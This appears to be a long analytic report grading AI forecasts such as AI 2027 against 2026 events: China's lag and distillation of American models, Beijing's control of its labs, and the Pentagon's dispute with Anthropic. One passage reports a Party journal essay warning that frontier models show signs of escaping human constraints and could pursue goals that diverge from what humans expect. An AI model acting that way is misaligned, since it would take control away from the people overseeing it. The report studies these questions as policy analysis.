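The lag formula gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation shortens China's lag. Epoch AI's compute shares imply a lag of about ten months, while the measured lag is six or seven. If distillation explained the entire difference, it would shorten the lag by three or four months. Its real contribution is likely smaller, because algorithms, the concentration of chips in a few labs and errors in the estimates probably explain some of the difference. This limit assumes that American labs have no large algorithmic lead for distillation to offset.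 If they do, distillation could shorten the lag by more.

### Countermeasures

Anthropic built software that looks for suspicious patterns in requests, tightened identity checks for some types of account, and started sharing information with other labs and cloud companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The White House promised in April to share intelligence with companies and develop best practices, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could hurt honest customers, because a lab can mistake heavy use for distillation.

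An article at Just Security argues that the labs' technical defenses have not worked well enough, and proposes sanctions and Entity List designations. The US government added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025 over alleged support for the Chinese military, but Z.ai has still produced some of China's best models. Diplomacy may also have discouraged the US government from acting. A writer at Lawfare pointed out in the spring that a dispute over chips could disrupt Trump's upcoming meeting with Xi Jinping.

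It is too early to measure the effect of these steps. Ahmed lists a distillation crackdown among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A lag of that length would be consistent with the rough estimate above that ending distillation completely would lengthen the lag to at most about ten months.

### Why Chinese labs give their weights away

In July 2024, a month after *Situational Awareness* appeared, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng gave an interview that contradicted it on several points. Liang said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing quickly, and that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed could not stop others from catching up. He expected DeepSeek's lasting value to come from its team, and thought publishing its work would attract talented people.

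Chinese labs probably release open weights for commercial reasons too. A lab with few chips can't serve the whole world, but anyone with their own chips can run an open model. Foreign companies that wouldn't send their data to China can run the model on their own computers. Labs in second place also give up less by doing this, since customers who want the best model would go elsewhere anyway. The Chinese state may benefit as well. According to State of AI, each installation of an open model can draw developers and tools toward the country it came from.

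Low prices help these models spread. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2 and that DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost about 90% less. In the spring, O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.7 on coding tests and cost far less.

Nobody knows exactly how widely companies use Chinese models, because a downloaded model can run without its developer knowing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, slightly more than American developers did. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open models had handled about 13% of its traffic over a year and nearly 30%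 in some weeks. Its customers like to try new models, so the share among ordinary businesses is probably lower.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Alibaba sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models of 2025, only as a service, while it gave away smaller ones. Moonshot launched K3 before it released the weights. But Chinese companies have not generally stopped releasing weights. The best Chinese models of April, June and July 2026, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, were all open. A Chinese lab that took the lead would have a better reason to stop releasing weights, because it would be giving away something customers couldn't get elsewhere.

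### Did open models fade?

Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall much further behind the best closed models within a couple of years, and that prediction *failed*. Epoch AI had once put the lag at about a year, while Edwards and Emberson put it at four to six months on average in early 2026.

His related claim that a few American labs would be far ahead is harder to grade, because he made an exception for leaked secrets and outsiders can't tell how many leaked. The exception didn't cover distillation, which has a similar effect to a leak but uses answers that the labs themselves sell.

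The prediction of an open-weight model in *AI 2027* is close enough to count as *held*. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model in early autumn 2025. If Agent-0 corresponds to a model from the very end of 2025, such as GPT-5.2, an open model didn't match it until June 2026, a few months late. The scenario doesn't say which country its open model comes from.

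### What copying does to the race

If a rival can copy most of a model's abilities within months, securing the weights and algorithms protects much less than Aschenbrenner hoped. One commenter on *How did Leopold do?* suggested there may be no arms race, because intelligence will be cheap and easy to get.

Kokotajlo took the opposite view in replies to the critic of *AI 2027*. He argued that a year is already a long time in AI and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, being a year behind "means irrelevance". In his scenario, for example, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that rate, DeepCent's two-month lag would equal more than eight years of ordinary progress.

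The critic asked how a model that terrifies its makers in 2028 could be harmless in 2029, when anyone can download an equally capable one. Kokotajlo answered that by then many superintelligent systems would be detecting terrorists and limiting the damage, but he said he wasn't confident. His answer depends on a very fast takeoff and a defense that works. If progress is slower, open models matter more, because many more groups would have time to use them before that defense exists.

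Copying alone is also unlikely to put a follower ahead. The student model in DeepSeek's experiment came close to its teacher's performance but didn't exceed it, and no Chinese model has led on a broad set of tests. A lab that adds its own research can still build a model that wins on particular tasks, as K3 did against Fable 5.

Distillation and open release make it very hard for the United States to deny China a given level of AI for long, but they don't remove the lead. The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, and a lead of one to two months would leave none. The measured lag is between the two.

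A lab that wants a longer lead can stop selling its best models, as OpenBrain does, but it then gives up the revenue that pays for its chips. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026. By the end of September, it was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Z.ai may have developed this ability independently or learned from other American models on sale. Holding back one model may therefore achieve little if a lab's competitors, or its own next release, offer similar abilities a few months later.

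## State control and concentration of AI in China

*AI 2027* makes its most specific prediction about China for mid-2026. The General Secretary, who has long preferred factories to software companies, listens to Party hawks and "commits fully to the big AI push he had previously tried to avoid". He starts to nationalize AI research. Companies have to start sharing information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government also creates the Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, a real plant on the Jiangsu coast. The zone will hold a huge new data center, with guarded housing and offices. By this point, almost half of China's AI compute serves the collective, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

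Chinese companies use most of their chips for other things, so pooling could redirect a lot of compute to AGI development. Dean estimated that AGI development in China used 2% or 3% of the world's compute in late 2024 (the forecast gives both figures) and would use 12% by the end of 2027, while China's total share hardly changed. By the lag formula, with *g* = 1, this four- to sixfold increase equals seven to nine months of lag. But companies that earn money from their chips in other ways are unlikely to give them up voluntarily, so the plan needs a government that can force them.

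### How large the zone is

A summary page for AI 2027 states, under the year 2026, that the zone has 10% of the world's AI compute. The full scenario gives smaller figures:

| Date in the scenario | China's share of world compute | Zone's share of China's compute | Zone's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% | Less than 50% | Less than 6% |
| February 2027 | About 12% | 40% | About 5% |
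| August 2027 | 10% | More than 50% | More than 5% |
| December 2027 | 10–13% | 70% | 7–9% |

The 6% is an upper limit because the collective uses almost half of China's compute, and some of those chips are outside Tianwan. A difference in dates doesn't explain the discrepancy either, since the zone is still below 10% at the end of 2027. The summary may give the country's figure instead of the zone's, since the scenario puts all of China at 10% in August 2027.

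Even 5% would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027 on Dean's growth path, or 27 data centers the size of Huawei's at Horinger. If the chips used as much electricity as Horinger's, they would need the output of about four large reactors. Nobody has publicly reported a data center like this at Tianwan.

### Dozens of competing companies

Chinese AI companies are competing fiercely rather than merging. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, while at the American frontier the contest is largely among three. The Chinese companies also have very different origins. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and many other products, released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter. Meituan, a food-delivery company,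 released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, so Chinese labs may not need a national project to train on domestic hardware.

The market is consolidating, though. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The 2025 exhibition featured more than 100 models, and the number had fallen sharply since then. Graylin attributes the fall to economic pressure, since Chinese customers pay little for text models. Companies leaving an expensive market are not evidence that the state ordered a merger.

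Chinese labs share a great deal of knowledge by publishing their methods and model weights. This gives them some of what the scenario's compulsory exchange would provide.

The chips are also spread among different companies. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that domestic chips were divided among various developers, which made large training runs harder. Huawei runs Horinger, ByteDance uses the large cluster in Malaysia, and the H200s that Beijing let in went to several internet companies. The government has some say over future supply. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the conference report, expects it to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers to allocate new manufacturing capacity. The government could eventually use this role to favor one lab, but so far the capacity serves competing chip designers.

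The prediction therefore *failed* on the merger, the compulsory sharing, the single site and the share of new chips going there. Adjusting the date for slower AI progress moves these events to December 2026, but no sign of them had appeared by the start of that month.

### Who pays for the labs

Chinese labs get much of their money from stock markets and private investors. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shanghai's STAR Market also accepts companies that have never made a profit, but valuations there are lower than on foreign exchanges. According to Graylin, Beijing is reluctant to let its leading companies list abroad, so Hong Kong is their main route to foreign capital.

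DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In June it raised over 50 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that founder Liang Wenfeng put in a controlling share and that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers. The others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026). A luggage maker later told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek (AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, 2026). That price values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan, or $52 billion (the headline's $67 billion is in Singapore dollars).

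State investors played a larger part in the next round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives details from company registration records:

- The investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, which the round valued at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).
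- Tencent and funds backed by CATL each contributed about 9.6% of the money.
- China Mobile, a state telecom company, and an entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%.
- China Telecom and affiliates of Meituan and NetEase also invested.

A 7.7% share of the vehicle amounts to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. Graylin called the company partly state-owned in July, and thinks its valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will guarantee its success. But these stakes are far from a takeover, and Jiang (2026) concluded in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the June funding round had strengthened Liang's control.

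Small stakes can still bring influence. State-linked investors took 1% "golden shares", which carry special rights such as a board seat, in a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Companies may be able to resist such investments, which wouldn't be an option under nationalization. Graylin heard that central and local governments were both seeking shares in AI startups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resisted because state ownership would put off foreign customers.

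### Subsidies, hubs and a national network

The government supports AI mostly by spreading its use. The State Council's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 aim for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *China’s computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually*. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so they would be no easier to meet if one Chinese lab overtook OpenAI. The blogger Tran (2026) counted more than fifty mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026.

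Both the central government and cities fund AI. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, less than DeepSeek alone raised in October 2026. Several cities issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, which would rent fewer than 5,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Local governments also offer startups office space and access to senior officials, which companies often value most, according to Graylin.

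Since 2022, Beijing has planned the location of data centers through a program called Eastern Data, Western Compute, which designated eight computing hubs and encouraged companies to build in western provinces with cheap electricity. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, is drafting a much larger plan for a network of AI data centers that would cost around 2 trillion yuan over five years. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, and local suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including chips.

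The draft is the nearest real counterpart to the Centralized Development Zone. It would put a large amount of compute under state companies, and a government that controls a network can more easily reserve it for one lab in an emergency. But the draft would connect existing sites across the country by 2028 instead of moving chips to one place. In September, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) likewise described a nationwide network. The 80% in the draft is unrelated to the 80% in *AI 2027*, which is the share of new chips that go to Tianwan.

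The planned spending averages $59 billion a year, about a tenth of the $600 billion that Dean forecast for AI data centers worldwide in 2026. At that scale, the network would probably not end China's compute shortage. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also warns that China may not produce enough chips for the plan.

State money also comes with pressure to buy Chinese chips. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Tran writes that the five-year plan turned this instruction into a formal ban on foreign chips, but other sources have not confirmed it.

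*China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by Strider and SCSP (2025), argues that China's entire data center build-out is a state-driven campaign and that the Chinese military is one of its main beneficiaries. If so, the state already has much of the control it needs without nationalizing any companies. But the military can use some data centers while the labs remain privately owned, and the competition among the labs is hard to explain by central planning.

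### Controls on people, companies and models

Beijing has also tightened other controls on AI companies. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company held their passports. This is the kind of protection a government gives to people it considers strategically important.

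The government has also intervened in a foreign takeover. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. In January, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. By July, Graylin had heard that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and then to register them. The rules mainly concern politically sensitive content. They let regulators block a product but don't require companies to share chips or research. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from the summer of 2026, one contributor said the government didn't appear to check new models for hacking or biological-weapons abilities.

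On November 3, 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China had no national law specifically on AI at the time. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, adds that the law would cover data, computing power and algorithms, and that officials plan safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. The officials gave no timetable. A law on computing power could eventually let the state direct chips to particular labs, but nothing announced so far would do this.

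### Could a merger be secret?

China has hidden large strategic projects before. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang points to the nuclear weapons and satellite program of the 1950s and 1960s, and to the Third Front, in which Mao built secret cities in the interior. Zhang argues that a frontier model would be easier to hide than mines and factories, because satellites can photograph a data center but can't show which chips are inside or what they are doing.

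This is a good reason to be cautious about a small secret project, which no public evidence can rule out, but *AI 2027* predicts something much bigger. Moving the country's best researchers would be hard to hide, since they belong to a small community with many foreign contacts, as Zhang acknowledges. A listed company such as Z.ai would have to tell its shareholders if the state took its chips. The separate labs also keep releasing strong new models, which they could hardly do if they had lost half their compute and their best staff.

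### Applications or AGI

Many observers think Beijing wants AI mainly as a tool for the economy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes AI in China as general-purpose infrastructure, which the government hopes will raise productivity as growth slows. Local officials have similar reasons to favor practical uses because, according to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. China's work on technical standards also favors practical uses. Of the 78 international AI standards whose development China has led, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

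The Party leadership has put this preference in writing. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The headline of the official account called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications (突出应用导向). Xi also told the session to use the "new whole-nation system", China's term for mobilizing resources across the country behind a strategic technology. But he tied this national effort to chips, software and practical use.

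The labs are more ambitious than the government. Jiang reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Graylin similarly found that Chinese companies define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A government that sees AGI this way has little reason to seize every chip for a race to superintelligence, since useful AI would still be useful if it arrived a few months later.

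Beijing was interested in AI well before 2026. Kim (2026) describes a 2017 state plan for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. *AI 2027* allows for some earlier interest, since its General Secretary has to overcome his reluctance, but it probably understates how long AI had been a national priority.

### The response to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was so capable at hacking that it gave Beijing a good reason to change course. Part of the response came in speeches by officials, including an NDRC vice minister who promised stronger prevention of AI risks in June. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control".

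A more concrete response may be restrictions on Chinese models. Reuters reported on July 7 that authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Graylin adds that the authorities had discussed these limits with large technology companies, and that the limits would cover unreleased models. But lab heads told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin suggests that the labs did not know about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than a ban on open weights.

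ChinaTalk's writers estimated what Beijing would do when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos. Three of them thought staged access, with ministries and trusted companies first, was at least as likely as any other outcome. They gave it a 45% to 65% chance, and gave a 10% to 20% chance that the state would keep the model for itself. Zhang put the chance of the state keeping it at 45%, partly because of China's history of secret projects. Jordan, another contributor, argued that Xi had learned from the earlier crackdown on technology companies that the state can't reliably produce breakthroughs itself.

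So far Beijing has been permissive. Moonshot and Z.ai both released the weights of their strongest models after the Reuters report. In a Chinese commentary from September, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周 (2026) celebrates the open weights of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as a joint breakthrough by three leading companies. 周 also reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one part of CyberGym, a hacking test, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. One test doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, but a government determined to keep hacking tools to itself would probably have stopped this release.

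Beijing also has no single body that tests frontier models before release. Triolo describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards organizations, of which the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most technically capable. There is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to companies' models. Chinese officials can easily summon a chief executive, but their oversight of models before release still depends heavily on informal contacts.

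### An intelligence explosion in a Party journal

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束). 青原 added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

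The wording was deliberate. An article on Qiushi's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the passage eleven days later. The translation is less certain, since some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. But the essay's next clause, about goals that diverge from human expectations, fits the stronger meaning.

It is harder to judge how much the essay reveals about policy. The warning takes up one sentence, after the risks of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest concerns the gap between rich and poor countries and the weakness of international rules. The essay blames unnamed countries for using export controls to split the AI industry, and it doesn't propose slowing AI development. Some readers therefore take the passage as the journal's own view. The passage could also serve diplomacy, because a shared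 danger strengthens China's case against American controls.

The essay shows that Party theorists can now discuss loss of control openly. This is a change from the summer, when Graylin found that regulators mostly understood AI safety as controlling information and that labs hardly considered loss of control. But Triolo, at the same conference, already saw the official view starting to broaden.

### Has Beijing woken up?

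If waking up means treating AI as a national priority, Beijing did so in its 2017 plan, years before the scenario begins. Harris's review was therefore right that Chinese leaders take AI seriously, but Aschenbrenner deserves less credit for predicting it. If waking up means recognizing that advanced AI could escape control, the Party has probably begun to, though the best evidence is a speech and an essay.

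In *AI 2027*, China "wakes up" when Beijing decides it must win a race to superintelligence and reorganizes the industry to do it. The evidence that this has happened is weak. Money from state telecoms, travel limits and possible controls on model exports show that Beijing sees the labs as strategic assets, and it could later build on these measures to tighten control. But Beijing has also refused hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips and let its best labs give their models to American competitors, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

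Xi's talk of openness may be meant for foreigners. Jordan compares the Shanghai speech to Xi's 2017 address at Davos, which praised open trade shortly before China used economic pressure against South Korea and other countries. The comparison is fair. A Chinese model that clearly surpassed Mythos would test it, because Beijing would have to decide whether to let a private company publish the weights of a model that Chinese intelligence services might want to keep as a weapon.

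## The US government as buyer, tester and regulator of frontier AI

In *AI 2027*, the US government gains influence over OpenBrain without owning any of it. In late 2026 the Defense Department "quietly but significantly" expands its direct contracts with the company for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although the department's procurement process slows the work. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its unreleased model Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI testing institute. The President then adds security requirements to the company's defense contract. After China steals the model, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

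OpenBrain cooperates with the executive branch throughout, because almost no one else could still stop it. In reality, the Pentagon blacklisted one of the leading American labs in 2026, and the two sides were still in court that November.

### Contracts and classified work

By July 2025, the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The military had used frontier models before then, mostly through other contractors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects.

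The prediction of growing direct contracts therefore *held*, more than a year early. The Pentagon announced the awards, so the growth wasn't especially quiet, but The Intercept had to sue for the detailed records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### Two forbidden uses

Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

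In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

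Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

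Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

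The military already used Claude in various operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the phase-out allowed that use to continue during the war with Iran. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

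Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, contained the government's whole rationale. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the claim about approving operations referred to a meeting where Anthropic said officials could call it in real time to request an exception. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

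### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenges to Trump's government-wide ban and to the designation under a 2010 law. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under a 2018 law.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
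|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Lin temporarily blocks the ban and the 2010-law designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Judges leave the 2018-law designation in force while they consider it |
| August 27 | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Judges uphold the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

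After the first two rulings, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. MeriTalk explained that defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

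The D.C. Circuit gave the military much more latitude. In April it weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude was a risk, according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both judges in the majority are Trump appointees. At the May hearing they had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

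Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand, but they conflict on whether the government needs some reason to suspect sabotage. Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

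Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Thayer's argument doesn't explain why the housing regulator had to drop Claude, or why a military supplier should have to stop using it in unrelated work.

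The Pentagon confirmed after Lin's August ruling that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the ruling. As of November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case before it. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

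### How much leverage the state had

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, so losing it was a fairly mild threat. The boycott was a much greater threat, because many large technology companies sell to the military. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It still kept both prohibitions, and it listed its shares on the stock market in November.

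The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out to Amodei in February. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). That would be about a month past the 180-day deadline the Pentagon set in March, but still fast for a department that *AI 2027* predicted would be slow to integrate AI.

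The fictional OpenBrain's American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it, so a government dealing with it would have less choice of supplier. The AI Futures Project found that the real leading labs were within two months of one another in 2025. The Pentagon could therefore exclude one of them without falling far behind, and each lab knew that a competitor would take its place.

The government's position was weaker when Anthropic had something that its rivals lacked. On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's employees gained access to an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that officials soon wanted for its hacking capabilities. By mid-April Amodei was discussing collaboration with the White House, and news reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which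 had declared Anthropic a security risk weeks earlier. In May, government lawyers defended that label while officials were still working out how to adopt Mythos (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Neither scenario described a public fight like this. In both, more powerful AI and fear of China draw the government and the labs closer together. The dispute is a poor match for *AI 2027*, although FutureSearch listed it among the parallels. OpenBrain's defense contract gives the government a way to gain more control over the company, whereas the dispute over Anthropic's contract ended with the Pentagon pushing Anthropic out.

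The courts also mattered far more than the scenarios suggest. They blocked much of the ban within a month, but had not settled the dispute after eight months. During an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, even a month could be too late for the courts to restrain either side. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so it is still unclear whether the government can force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms.

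### Mythos and early access

Briefings on an unreleased model came at least ten months earlier than in the scenario. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos Preview before it gave anyone outside the company access, and it announced the model on April 7, 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed correctly that officials would be most interested in hacking. But in their scenario only a few dozen officials know the full extent of the abilities of Agent-2, the unreleased model, while Anthropic announced Mythos publicly and offered it for defensive security work.

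Government testing before release had begun earlier. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

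Trump went further on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

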